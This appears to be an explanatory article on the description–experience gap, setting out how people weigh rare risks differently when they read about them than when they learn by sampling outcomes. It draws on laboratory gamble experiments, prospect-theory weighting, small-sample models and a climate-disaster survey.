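# The description–experience gap in judging rare catastrophic risks

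## Two ways of learning about a rare risk

People who read the probability of a rare event tend to choose as if the event were more likely than stated, while people who learn about it by watching outcomes one at a time tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. This difference is called the description–experience gap. Psychologists reported it in three papers in 2003 and 2004, all on small monetary gambles, and others have since found it in consumer choice, financial risk-taking and medical judgement. The gap is relevant to any danger that people often hear about but almost never experience, such as a volcanic eruption, a pandemic or, in recent years, the disasters that some researchers fear from advanced AI.

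In a decision from description, a person chooses based on stated outcomes and probabilities, or on a warning or an account, without having lived through the outcomes. In a decision from experience, a person chooses based on outcomes they have observed one at a time. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. A parent who looks up its side effects reads that about 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The family doctor knows the same figures but also remembers many vaccinated children, hardly any of whom had either side effect. The two may disagree about the vaccine even if both have understood the figures correctly.

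Psychologists say that the parent overweights the rare event and the doctor underweights it. This means that the parent chooses as if the event were more probable than it is, and the doctor chooses as if it were less probable. The terms don't describe what probability either would estimate if asked.

In one problem that shows the gap well, a person must choose between losing 3 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 3.2 on average (0.1 × 32), so the sure loss is slightly better, but anyone who treats the 10% as if it were 9% should prefer the gamble. Most people who read the problem take the sure loss, while most who learn it from experience take the gamble.

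### Three laboratory set-ups

To study learning from experience, researchers replace the written problem with two buttons on a computer screen. Each button stands for one option, and clicking it draws a random outcome from that option. The participant starts out knowing nothing about either button. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, distinguish three versions of this procedure.

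With free sampling, participants can click the buttons without gaining or losing money. In the running problem, one button always shows a loss of 3, and the other shows a loss of 32 about once in ten clicks and 0 otherwise. Participants click in any order for as long as they like, then make one choice that counts for money.

With partial feedback, every click affects the participant's earnings, starting with the first. The participant chooses repeatedly, often for a hundred rounds or more, and sees only the chosen button's payoff. Earning and learning can conflict because the participant uses the same clicks for both. Someone who hits the loss of 32 early may abandon that button and never find out that it is usually harmless. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

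With full feedback, every click still counts, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid. Participants can therefore learn about an option even while avoiding it, and they choose the safe button less often than under partial feedback.

Situations outside the laboratory match the experimental conditions only roughly. A family that moves away from a volcano will still hear whether it erupted, which resembles full feedback. A motorcyclist who gives up riding after a crash never learns how later rides would have gone, which resembles partial feedback. The experiments did not test either situation.

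Greg Barron and Ido Erev, whose 2003 paper was one of the three that established the gap, gave participants the running problem with partial feedback. Blavatskyy (2003) reports in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* that participants chose the gamble 60% of the time, averaged over 400 rounds. Barron and Erev also had participants choose between a sure gain of 3 and an 80% chance of gaining 4. Participants chose the gamble 63% of the time, whereas only 20% of people chose it in 1979, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave them the same problem in writing.

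### The 2004 experiment

Barron and Erev's participants learned from experience and chose hundreds of times, while Kahneman and Tversky's read descriptions and chose once. Either difference could have produced the gap. Hertwig and colleagues separated the two by using free sampling, in which people learn from experience but make only one choice that counts.

They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and took six problems from Barron and Erev. Half the students read the problems on a screen, and half explored them with the two buttons. Within each half, 25 students worked on three of the problems and 25 on the other three. Everyone received $4.50 for coming and 2 cents for each point won. The researchers counted an outcome as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary.

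The table gives the share of students who chose the option with the better average outcome. Where it lists only one outcome and its probability, the other outcome was 0.

| Option with the better average | Other option | Rare event | Chose the better average, from description | Chose the better average, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of gaining 4 | Sure gain of 3 | Gaining nothing | 36% | 88% |
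| 20% chance of gaining 4 | 25% chance of gaining 3 | Gaining 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of gaining 32 | Sure gain of 3 | Gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of gaining 32 | 25% chance of gaining 3 | Gaining 32 | 64% | 12% |

In the running problem, 64% of the readers took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3.

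In all six rows of the table, the rare event, good or bad, counted for less among the students who had sampled the options than among those who had read descriptions of them, so the table does not support the conclusion that experience makes people reckless. When the rare event was a large win, the students who had sampled were the more cautious group, and only 20% of them gave up a sure 3 for a 10% chance of 32. When the rare event was avoiding a loss of 4, they again leaned towards the sure option.

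The shares in the sampling group also correlated at 0.93 across the problems with those that Barron and Erev had found with repeated choices. Making one choice rather than hundreds changed little, so Hertwig and colleagues attributed the underweighting to direct experience. Sampling error explains part of it. The students stopped after a median of 15 draws over both buttons, and many saw the rare event less often than expected or never.

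The experiment is limited as evidence about disasters. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 students at one university, so one student's choice changes it by 4 percentage points. Each point in the experiment was worth 2 cents, so the worst outcome anyone faced was a loss of 64 cents.

### How large the gap is

Later data remove the worry about a sample of 25 students. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets on free sampling and close variants, from searches that ran to December 2016. In these data, 4,400 people made 45,239 decisions from experience and 2,208 people made 31,353 from description. The original researchers supplied the raw data for nearly all the data sets, which made it possible to reanalyse individual choices.

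One measure of the gap is how often people chose the option that underweighting the rare event would favour, and here the two groups differed by 9.7 percentage points. The other is how often choices matched the predictions of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, which gives small stated probabilities extra weight. Here the groups differed by 13.4 points. The data showed mild signs of publication bias, but correcting for it did not change the result. Paying participants a bonus that depended on their choices made no detectable difference either, though laboratory bonuses are small.

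The averages combine two kinds of choice for which the gap is quite different. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives an average gap of 18.7 points when people choose between a gamble and a sure thing, as in the running problem. With a gap that size, if 40 in 100 people who read a description take the gamble, about 59 in 100 of those who sample it will. When both options are gambles, the gap is 7 points. The 2018 article gives about 20 and 7.5, a negligible difference. However, the 7-point figure depends on the measure, and it falls to 2.1 points in a simple count of choices that fit underweighting. Wulff and colleagues suggest that this is because two gambles may each contain a rare event, and the effects on the two can cancel.

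Buying insurance or moving off a flood plain means accepting a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one, and the description–experience gap is large in choices of that kind. But many precautions, such as vaccines, carry rare harms of their own, and a choice between two risky options may show little gap or none.

In choices between a gamble and a sure thing, the gap also widened as the rare event became less probable. For events with a probability of 5% or less, it averaged 13.3 points across both kinds of choice combined. The pooled data do not support extending this trend to events with an annual probability of one in ten thousand, because gambles in this literature seldom involve probabilities far below 1%.

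For the same type of problem, partial feedback produces gaps similar in size to those from free sampling. In Hertwig and Wulff's summary, the partial-feedback gap is 22.7 points for choices between a gamble and a sure thing and 7.9 points for choices between two gambles. The overall average is about twice as large with partial feedback (21.4 points) as with free sampling (9.7 points), mostly because choices between a gamble and a sure thing made up 86% of the choices in the feedback studies and only 28% in the sampling studies. When Wulff and colleagues compared only such choices with a rare event of 15% probability or less, the gaps were 27.6 points with partial feedback and 23.5 points with free sampling.

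There is no pooled figure of this kind for full feedback. Hertwig and Erev show the same pattern in six problems, with 20 people in each set-up and 100 rounds per problem. They note that people still give rare events too little weight after a hundred rounds in which they see every outcome, which too few draws cannot explain.

### Four states of knowledge

In the laboratory, the experimenter decides who reads a description of a risk and who learns about it by sampling outcomes. In ordinary life, a person may have a description, experience, both or neither, and Hertwig and Wulff treat these as four states of knowledge that call for different predictions. Their example is the decision whether to vaccinate a child against measles, mumps and rubella, and they acknowledge that applying results from experiments with gambles to this decision is an extrapolation.

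A first-time parent knows the risks of a vaccine only from descriptions. Between 2 and 16 in every 10,000 vaccinated children have a seizure brought on by fever. People in laboratory studies tend to give too much weight to rare events they read about, which suggests that a parent who reads this figure will too. If a website lists only side effects, the parent will tend to overweight the harms of the vaccine alone. A fact box, a short table of a treatment's harms and benefits, can also show the rare harms of staying unvaccinated, and the parent will then tend to overweight both.

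A doctor who ignores the statistics relies only on experience from their own practice. If 2 in 10,000 doses cause a seizure, this doctor must give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing at least one, and 23,024 to be 99% sure of it. Most such doctors will never have seen one, and Hertwig and Wulff expect them to act as if the risk hardly existed. The few who have seen one may give the risk too much weight for a while.

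Most doctors have learned about the risk in both ways, since they know the statistics and have given thousands of doses. South Koreans have also learned about the threat from North Korea in both ways. They have heard the warnings and lived through 147 North Korean missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, to which they mostly respond with little concern. The same public reacted quickly and forcefully to COVID-19, five years after an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, had caused panic in the country. Hertwig and Wulff attribute both reactions to experience. Their explanation is plausible, but it is anecdotal and was fitted after the event, and South Korea differs from other countries in many other ways.

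Researchers in Wuhan had neither a description of the risk nor experience of it when the first reports of a new infection reached them. They had no test, no case counts and no settled way to classify patients. Research on the gap does not predict how people judge risk in this situation. People have to reason by analogy instead, such as by asking whether a new virus is more like a cold or more like MERS.

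The four overlap. Reading a survivor's story is itself a kind of experience, and it conveys more of the original event than a percentage does. Nobody has settled how far watching others come to harm counts as experiencing that harm.

### Why catastrophes are the hard case

With most risks, a person who has only read about them can go on to gather experience that will eventually include the bad outcome. Someone who clicks seven times on the button with a 10% chance of losing 32 will see that loss a little more than half the time. But only about 5% of people who live for fifty years with a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a disaster will experience one. The other 95% gain experience only of times when the disaster could have happened and did not. Successful prevention makes this safe experience more common. Vaccination has left few people in recent generations with any memory of measles, and Hertwig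 and Wulff suspect that some now conclude that the disease is nothing to worry about.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, uses worry to explain why the governments and citizens of many countries showed little concern about global warming at the time. Evidence from several domains indicates that people take precautions against hazards that worry them and do nothing about those that don't. Worry depends heavily on recent personal experience, and most people had not yet suffered any consequence that they could recognise as caused by warming, so they were not worried and did little. Hertwig and Erev apply the same reasoning to rare hazards in general, arguing that people show too little concern about a hazard until it occurs and then too much.

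Weber proposed supplying the missing experience artificially, perhaps with simulations of what warming would do to a person's home or to places they care about. She cautioned that more worry about the climate could mean less worry about other risks that deserve it, and that worry might be necessary for sensible action but not enough to produce it.

Weber argued that people who read climate warnings give a described disaster too little weight, whereas participants in the laboratory gave a described rare loss too much. The two can be reconciled if readers of climate warnings are also drawing on experience. A student who reads about a 10% chance of losing 32 has no history with that gamble, but someone who reads about climate change has lived through decades of mostly ordinary weather. The measures also differ, since Weber was writing about worry and precautions, and the experiments recorded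 choices between gambles worth a few cents.

Floods and earthquakes happen often enough that some people have lived through one and can describe it to others. Everyone who describes an unprecedented catastrophe does so without having experienced it.

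## Why a described rare risk weighs so much

Someone working out the average result of a gamble multiplies each outcome by its probability. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people instead multiply it by a decision weight, which for a rare outcome is larger than the probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

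Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and g is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. If g were 1, every weight would equal its probability. When g is below 1, small probabilities get weights above their stated values, and moderate and large ones get weights below them. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of g was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains.

For a 10% chance of a loss, 0.1^0.69 is about 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is about 0.930. They add up to 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives 0.170, so the 10% risk counts as about 17%. The same calculation for other probabilities gives these weights:

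| Stated probability of the loss | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77.5% | 0.9 |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the pattern by proposing that people judge probabilities relative to impossibility and certainty, and that a change matters more the closer it is to either one. An increase from 0% to 10% makes an impossible event possible, so it affects a choice more than an increase from 30% to 40%.

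The weight can determine the choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Prospect theory also assumes that each further unit lost hurts slightly less than the one before, so a loss of x counts as x^0.88. (Another constant makes losses weigh more than gains, but it multiplies both options here and so doesn't affect the choice.) A loss of 3 then counts as 2.63 and a loss of 32 as 21.1. At its true probability, the gamble counts as a loss of 0.1 × 21.1 = 2.11, which is smaller than 2.63, so the person should gamble. With a weight of 17%, the gamble counts as a loss of 3.59, so the person should take the sure loss. The choice switches once the weight passes about 12.5%.

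Most readers do take the sure loss, but that alone doesn't establish the weighting, because the sure loss is also slightly better on average. The formula also predicts choices less well in the matching problem about gains, where the options are a sure 3 or a 10% chance of 32. It counts the 10% as about 19%, enough to make the gamble more attractive than the sure 3, but only 48% of the readers in the 2004 experiment chose the gamble.

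### Where the formula comes from

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble and a list of seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list narrowed down the sure amount that the student valued the same as the gamble.

The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 like a sure loss of $8, although the average loss was only $5. The formula also gives about $8, but it fits less well at 1%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 like a sure loss of $3 and a 1% chance of losing $400 like a sure loss of $14, whereas the formula gives about $5 and $10. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 0.8% weight for a 0.1% risk is an extrapolation.

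The list of sure amounts may itself affect the answer. Erev, Glozman and Hertwig (2008) tested this in *What impacts the impact of rare events* with 75 Technion students, who learned the odds of several gambles by drawing red and blue cards and then compared each gamble with a list of sure amounts. The middle of the list lay towards the gamble's rare outcome in one version and towards the common one in another.

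For the 10% chance of losing 32, the first kind of list implied that 65% of students would rather lose 3 for certain, and the second kind implied that 37% would. For a 10% chance of gaining 32, the implied share who would gamble instead of taking a sure 3 fell from 81% to 11%. Erev and colleagues conclude that weights inferred in this way hold for similar lists but may not hold elsewhere. Tversky and Kahneman also used lists, so their method may explain some of the 7-point difference between a 10% chance and the 17% weight they found for it. It cannot explain all of the overweighting, because readers in many other experiments chose directly between two options without a list.

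### Effects that need no stated probability

Many warnings contain no number to put into the formula. Erev and colleagues argue that simply presenting a rare event increases its influence on a choice, which they call the mere-presentation effect. A well-known preference for certainty leads people to care more about the difference between 99% and 100% than about the difference between 10% and 11%. In one study, Erev and colleagues reversed this preference by changing whether they spelled out the rare outcome.

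The 2004 experiment fits the same account, since its readers knew from the start that they could lose 32, while the students who clicked buttons could discover that loss only by drawing it. Mentioning the loss cannot explain the whole gap between the two groups, because sampling error also contributed. People are also not always wrong to raise their estimate of a risk when they hear it mentioned, since they may not have known it was possible.

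Imagining an event can raise its judged probability even when it adds no information. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge probability partly by how easily examples come to mind. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, applied the idea to events that had not happened. In his first experiment, with 97 undergraduates, he asked participants to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, imagining a result led people to judge it more likely. Hertwig and Wulff cite a similar result for people who imagined committing an armed robbery and being arrested. In some studies of this kind, the exercise also changed what people did.

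The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the event. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case. The defendant claimed that a DNA match with the crime scene was a coincidence, and jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily picture other people whose DNA would also match. An unprecedented disaster may be hard to picture, so people could give it too little weight unless a scenario helps them imagine it. This is an inference from experiments on jurors and elections, none of which tested it.

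A description can also raise an event's total weight by breaking it into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each part brings to mind its own reasons to expect the event, so "a flood, a fire or an earthquake" may seem more likely than "a natural disaster" even though it covers fewer cases.

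Craig Fox and Tversky tested the idea with bets on the 1995 US basketball championship, when eight teams were left in four divisions. Each bet paid $160 if a named team, division or conference won. As Erev and colleagues recount, the median price people gave was $49 for the bet on Chicago, $29 for Indiana, and $49 for the division that contained both. The two team bets together covered the same outcomes as the division bet, but their prices added up to $78.

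Erev and colleagues suspect that the list of sure amounts also contributed. The amounts ran from $0 to $160, with a midpoint of $80, while a bet on an average team was worth $20. If the midpoint pulled each price upwards, the total price of two bets on single teams would rise more than the price of one bet on their division. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from support theory.

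### Climate disasters in a national survey

A detailed story can seem more probable than the broader event that contains it, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. For example, a disaster caused by climate change can't be more probable than a disaster from any cause, because the second includes the first. In *Big News*, Dietrich, Müller and Schoenle (2023) report an instance of the fallacy from a survey of US consumers that collected 22,835 responses between October 2020 and July 2021.

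In the survey's main question on disasters, respondents estimated the probability that, within 12 months, a natural disaster would do damage worth about 5% of US economic output. The average answer was 16% and the median was 10%. No US disaster had been that large between 1980 and 2019. In a follow-up in November 2022, Dietrich and colleagues asked the question without its reference to climate change and got considerably lower answers. They interpret this as the conjunction fallacy, because respondents seemed to find disasters due to climate change more likely than disasters in general.

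The wording of the original question makes this evidence for the fallacy weak. The question opened by stating that climate change was likely to increase the risk of natural disasters, then asked how likely a large disaster was, without limiting it to disasters that climate change would cause. A respondent who believed the opening statement could give a higher number without being inconsistent. The result illustrates the effect of mere mention, with some information added, at least as well as it illustrates the fallacy.

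In *The Expectations Channel of Climate Change*, an earlier draft of the study, Dietrich, Müller and Schoenle (2021) state that media coverage increases the judged probability of a disaster by up to 7 percentage points. They compared people who followed the news with people who followed neither a major television station nor a major newspaper. After adjusting for state and personal characteristics such as age and income, they found that the second group's answers were 6.9 points lower. The difference is 5 points in the 2023 version, which has more responses. People chose their own news, so the difference may partly reflect that those already worried about the climate followed more of it.

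The survey also included an experiment in which randomly chosen respondents, before answering, read extracts from a *USA Today* article that linked the hurricanes and wildfires of 2020 to global warming. In the 2021 draft's main analysis, the article raised judged probability by 0.9 to 1.8 points, depending on which respondents and controls were included. In the 2023 version, the increase was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, or 0.9 points after Dietrich and colleagues removed the quarter of respondents with the highest answers.

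Years of coverage could have a larger effect than a single article, because people grow more confident in a statement when they hear it repeatedly, whether or not it is true. The randomised result shows a small effect of one description. The 5-to-7-point difference does not show how much of the rest the media caused.

Reassuring facts had a similarly limited effect. Other respondents read that the United States had experienced 197 natural disasters in 20 years and that even the largest had cost less than 1% of output. They gave probabilities about 1.4 points lower than respondents who read nothing, which left their average far above what the record suggests. Dietrich and colleagues think people were most likely overestimating a rare and salient event, although high answers could be right if the country has been lucky or the climate is changing faster than the record shows.

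In the survey, respondents who put the probability of a disaster 1 point higher were also 0.25 points more likely to say that they had avoided a flight. This is a correlation between two self-reports, and general concern about the climate could produce both.

### When the probability is very small

The weighting formula raises a 1 in 10,000 risk to about 17 in 10,000, and it inflates still rarer events by ever larger factors. But Kahneman and Tversky did not believe that people behave so regularly. They wrote in 1979 that people have a limited ability to understand extreme probabilities, and so either neglect highly unlikely events or overweight them. They repeated the warning in 1992 and expected people to avoid unlikely losses only when the outcomes were not extreme. The formula is therefore least reliable for catastrophes, which are both extreme and very improbable.

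People differed even at probabilities that the 1992 experiment could measure. For losses with a probability of 10% or less, most of the 25 students priced the gamble as worse than its average loss, as overweighting predicts. Three students mostly did the opposite, two of them in 80% of their choices. The formula uses median estimates, so it doesn't show this variation.

The disagreement matters more when a risk is small enough for some people to ignore. In an invented example, 100 households each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 next year, an average loss of $10. If every household used the formula's weight of 0.84%, each would pay up to about $44 for insurance, and all 100 would buy a policy priced at $20. If instead 80 households ignored the risk and 20 treated it as a 4.2% risk, the average weight would still be 0.84%, but only the 20 would buy the policy. An average weight therefore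 cannot predict how many people will take a precaution. A warning could raise the average just by frightening the 20 further.

Judged probabilities in the climate survey were similarly spread out. Nearly 10% of respondents gave a disaster a probability above 75%, while half gave it 10% or less, so the average of 16% describes few of them well.

Erev and colleagues partly explain when people neglect a rare event and when they exaggerate it. Their participants overweighted a rare outcome when the experimenters presented it explicitly and compared the gamble with amounts close to it. They underweighted it when the experimenters didn't mention it and used amounts far from it. If this carries over to real hazards, the same person could ignore a risk one day and exaggerate it the next, depending on how the subject came up. The gambles had stakes of a few dollars, so applying the account to disasters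 is a further extrapolation.

A scenario without a probability is even less like the laboratory gambles than a small stated probability is, because readers must first judge how likely the events are before they can overweight or neglect that likelihood. In a gamble, they are told the chance is 10% and only have to decide how much that should count. Fox and Tversky used this two-stage account to explain the basketball bets, in which people knew the prize but not the odds. Mentioning an event, describing it vividly and listing its causes can all raise the first judgement. However, a reader who regards the story as fiction may judge the probability to be zero, and the formula gives a zero-probability event no weight.

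Unknown odds also change how people choose. Tversky and Kahneman cite Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 finding that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions. Tversky and Kahneman did not fit their weights to gambles with unknown odds, so their 17% weight for a described 10% risk can't be used to estimate how much weight people will give a scenario without stated odds. The weight could be higher or lower, and it may vary more among readers of the same scenario than among readers of the same percentage.

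## How experience changes the weight of a rare event

Someone who learns about a risk from experience may never find out that the rare event can happen, because a short run of safe occasions looks the same whether the risk is small or absent.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a rare event occurs independently with probability p on each occasion. The chance that it doesn't happen on one occasion is 1 − p, so the chance that it doesn't happen in n occasions is (1 − p)^n. For a 10% risk and 7 occasions, this is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

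Setting (1 − p)^n equal to one half and solving for n gives the number of occasions at which a person is as likely as not to have seen the event:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

For a 5% risk, this is −0.693 / −0.0513, or 13.5. Most people who have had 13 occasions or fewer have therefore never seen the event, as Erev points out in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. Hertwig and Wulff's figure of 3,466 vaccinations comes from the same calculation with a probability of 2 in 10,000. The last column of the table uses 1% instead of one half, which gives the number of occasions after which 99% of people have seen the event at least once.

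| Probability on each occasion | Most people have seen nothing after | 99% of people have seen it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 3 occasions | 21 occasions |
| 1 in 10 | 6 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 13 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 68 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 692 | 4,603 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 3,465 | 23,024 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,146 | 4,605,168 |

The middle column is roughly 0.7 divided by the probability, so people need ten times as many occasions to have an even chance of seeing an event that is ten times rarer. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million risk once a day would take about 1,900 years to reach an even chance. The calculation fails if the risk changes over time or if a disaster on one occasion makes another more likely.

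Small samples lead some people to overestimate how often a rare event happens and others to underestimate it. Of the people who click 7 times on the button with a 10% chance of losing 32, about 48% see no loss, 37% see one and 15% see two or more. One loss in 7 clicks is a rate of about 14%, which is above the true rate, and the observed rate averages 10% across everyone. But the largest group sees no losses, so its members have no reason to avoid the button.

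*The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2012) reports that students in the 2004 experiment drew about 7 times from each button, and 44% of their samples did not include the rare event. Averaged across the problems, 78% of the students saw it less often than its probability implied. Hertwig compares them to bumblebees, whose foraging led the biologist Leslie Real to conclude that they underrate rare rewards because they judge a type of flower by only a few visits.

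Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac suggest one reason people stop so early, even though another click takes only a few seconds. Small samples make options look further apart than they are, and Hertwig and Pleskac call this the amplification effect. In the choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, the sure loss is better by 0.2 on average. Someone who clicks 7 times on the gamble and sees no loss compares an average of 0 with a sure loss of 3. The gamble now looks better by 3, which is 15 times the true difference, so the choice looks easy and more clicks look pointless.

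### Why more experience doesn't close the gap

Hertwig recounts several tests of whether people neglect rare events only because they see too few outcomes. If so, seeing more outcomes should end the neglect. Robin Hau and colleagues first repeated the 2004 experiment and found a gap of 27 percentage points. They then raised the stakes tenfold, so participants drew a median of 33 times instead of 11, and the gap fell to 13 points. When they told participants to draw 100 times, the gap was 17 points.

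Christoph Ungemach and colleagues removed sampling error by having each participant draw 80 times and arranging the outcomes so that every rare event appeared exactly as often as its probability implied. These participants' choices still differed by an average of 15 points from those of people who read descriptions.

In another test, Tim Rakow and colleagues paired each person who sampled with a partner who read a description of exactly what that person had seen. If someone drew ten times and saw one loss, their partner read that the chance of a loss was 10%. The gap between description and experience disappeared. Hau and colleagues later repeated the test with samples of different sizes. Partners made similar choices when the sample was 5 draws, but their choices diverged when it was 50.

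Rakow and colleagues may have found no gap because the amplification effect made the choices in their study too easy. A sample of 5 draws often makes one option look much better than the other, so nearly everyone chooses that option, whether they saw the draws or read about them. A sample of 50 leaves the options looking more similar, so how people learned about them can affect the choice.

Researchers have also fitted prospect theory's weighting formula to choices from experience. Hau and colleagues found values of the parameter g very close to 1, which means that people gave probabilities almost their true weight. With their value for losses, 0.93, a 10% risk counts as about 11%, compared with 17% in Tversky and Kahneman's data on described gambles. Ungemach and colleagues also found that people who learn from experience don't give rare events the extra weight that people who read descriptions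 do, but their fit put the weight below the true probability.

### Relying on a few occasions out of many

A person with thousands of past experiences may still base each decision on a few of them. For example, a person might choose between a button that always pays 0 and one that pays 1 with a probability of 90% and loses 10 otherwise. The second button loses 0.1 per round on average, so a person who plays many rounds should avoid it.

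Suppose that before each choice the person recalls 3 past rounds at random and picks the button that did better in them. The chance that none of the 3 rounds contains the loss is 0.9^3, or 73%, and the gamble then looks like a sure gain of 1. If any of them contains the loss, the gamble's average in the sample is at best −2.7, so the person plays safe. The person therefore gambles 73% of the time, whether after a hundred rounds or a hundred thousand, so more experience neither worsens nor cures the neglect of the loss.

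Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave this gamble to people recruited online. At least 25 participants each chose between the two buttons 100 times and saw what both had paid after every round. They gambled 71% of the time. The close match with a sample of 3 is partly luck, since real people differ in how many rounds they consider and sometimes choose carelessly.

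Better evidence that people rely on small samples comes from competitions in which organisers publish some of people's choices between gambles and invite researchers to predict the rest. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, count four such competitions won by models that assume reliance on small samples. Erev helped to organise all four, but in at least the most recent one, the organisers published the test results only after the deadline.

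Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe that competition in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. Twenty teams or individuals submitted models, which they could train on 210 problems before predicting the average choices in 60 new ones. The winner was a machine-learning system whose inputs included the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second, by a margin that was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th.

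Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with prospect theory on choices people made between gambles they had read about, without feedback, which is the situation prospect theory was designed for. They scored each model by how many people's choices they would have to average to predict the next person's choice equally well. BEAST scored 15, and the better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.

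BEAST values an option by adding together its estimated average payoff, the mean of a few imagined outcomes, and random noise. The calibrated model uses three imagined outcomes, according to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026). The model produces these outcomes in four ways. In one, it draws outcomes according to their true probabilities, which usually leaves out a rare event. In another, it treats all outcomes as equally likely, which gives a rare event too much weight. BEAST's success therefore supports the idea that people act on a few cases, but it doesn't by itself show that they neglect rare events.

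### Why people would use so little of what they know

The simplest explanation is that people recall recent outcomes most easily, and a rare event has usually not happened recently. Hertwig describes models in which a person keeps a running estimate of an option's value and shifts it towards each new outcome. If the person moves the estimate a fifth of the way each time, the newest outcome accounts for 20% of it and an outcome from ten rounds earlier for about 2%. Even after long experience, only the most recent outcomes have much influence on the estimate.

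The evidence for the memory account is mixed. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each student's draws influenced the choice more than the first half did, but Hau and colleagues and Rakow and colleagues found that this effect explained little of the gap. The memory account also implies that people avoid a gamble most strongly just after a loss and gradually return to it, but people in these experiments don't follow that pattern.

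Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev proposed a different explanation in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015). They suggested that people look for past occasions similar to the present one, judging similarity partly by the outcomes that came just before, and repeat the choice that worked best on those occasions. This takes more mental effort than remembering the latest outcomes, but people still rely on a small sample because few past occasions match.

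Erev illustrates the idea with two buttons over 15 rounds. The bottom button always pays 0. The top one pays −1 three times, then 2, and repeats this pattern until round 15, which ends a run of three −1s. The top button has lost 0.4 per round on average, yet most people would choose it in round 16. They rely on the 3 rounds that came after three −1s in a row and ignore the other 12, which is sensible if the pattern is real. Plonsky and colleagues simulated many environments in which payoffs changed over time, and found that relying only on rounds that had followed the same sequence worked better than relying on the latest rounds.

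In most experiments on the gap the payoffs are random, so searching for patterns only discards information. Erev calculates the effect for round 64 of the gamble that loses 10 with 10% probability and otherwise gains 1. He assumes that a person notes the gamble's last three payoffs, finds the earlier rounds that followed the same sequence, and chooses whichever button did better in those rounds.

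| The gamble's last three payoffs | Expected number of similar earlier rounds | Chance that the gamble looks better in them |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 44.0 | 49.5% |
| −10, 1, 1 | 4.7 | 59.3% |
| 1, −10, 1 | 4.8 | 59.1% |
| 1, 1, −10 | 4.8 | 60.2% |

Three gains in a row have a probability of 0.9^3, or 73%, so about 44 of the 60 available rounds match them. A particular sequence with one loss has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8%, so only about 5 rounds match. There is a 59% chance that none of those 5 rounds contains a loss, in which case the person will gamble. The recent loss therefore makes the person more willing to gamble, because they consider only a few unusual rounds, most of which ended well.

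The example explains why people react oddly to a loss better than it explains how often they gamble. Someone who followed this rule at round 64 would gamble slightly more than half the time, well below the 71% that Horowitz and Plonsky observed. Erev and Marx suggest that people use many kinds of resemblance at once, and that when none fits well, they choose as if they were relying on a few random past rounds. They acknowledge that this general view of people as classifiers doesn't yield testable predictions, so its support comes from the more specific models.

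### What people do after a rare loss

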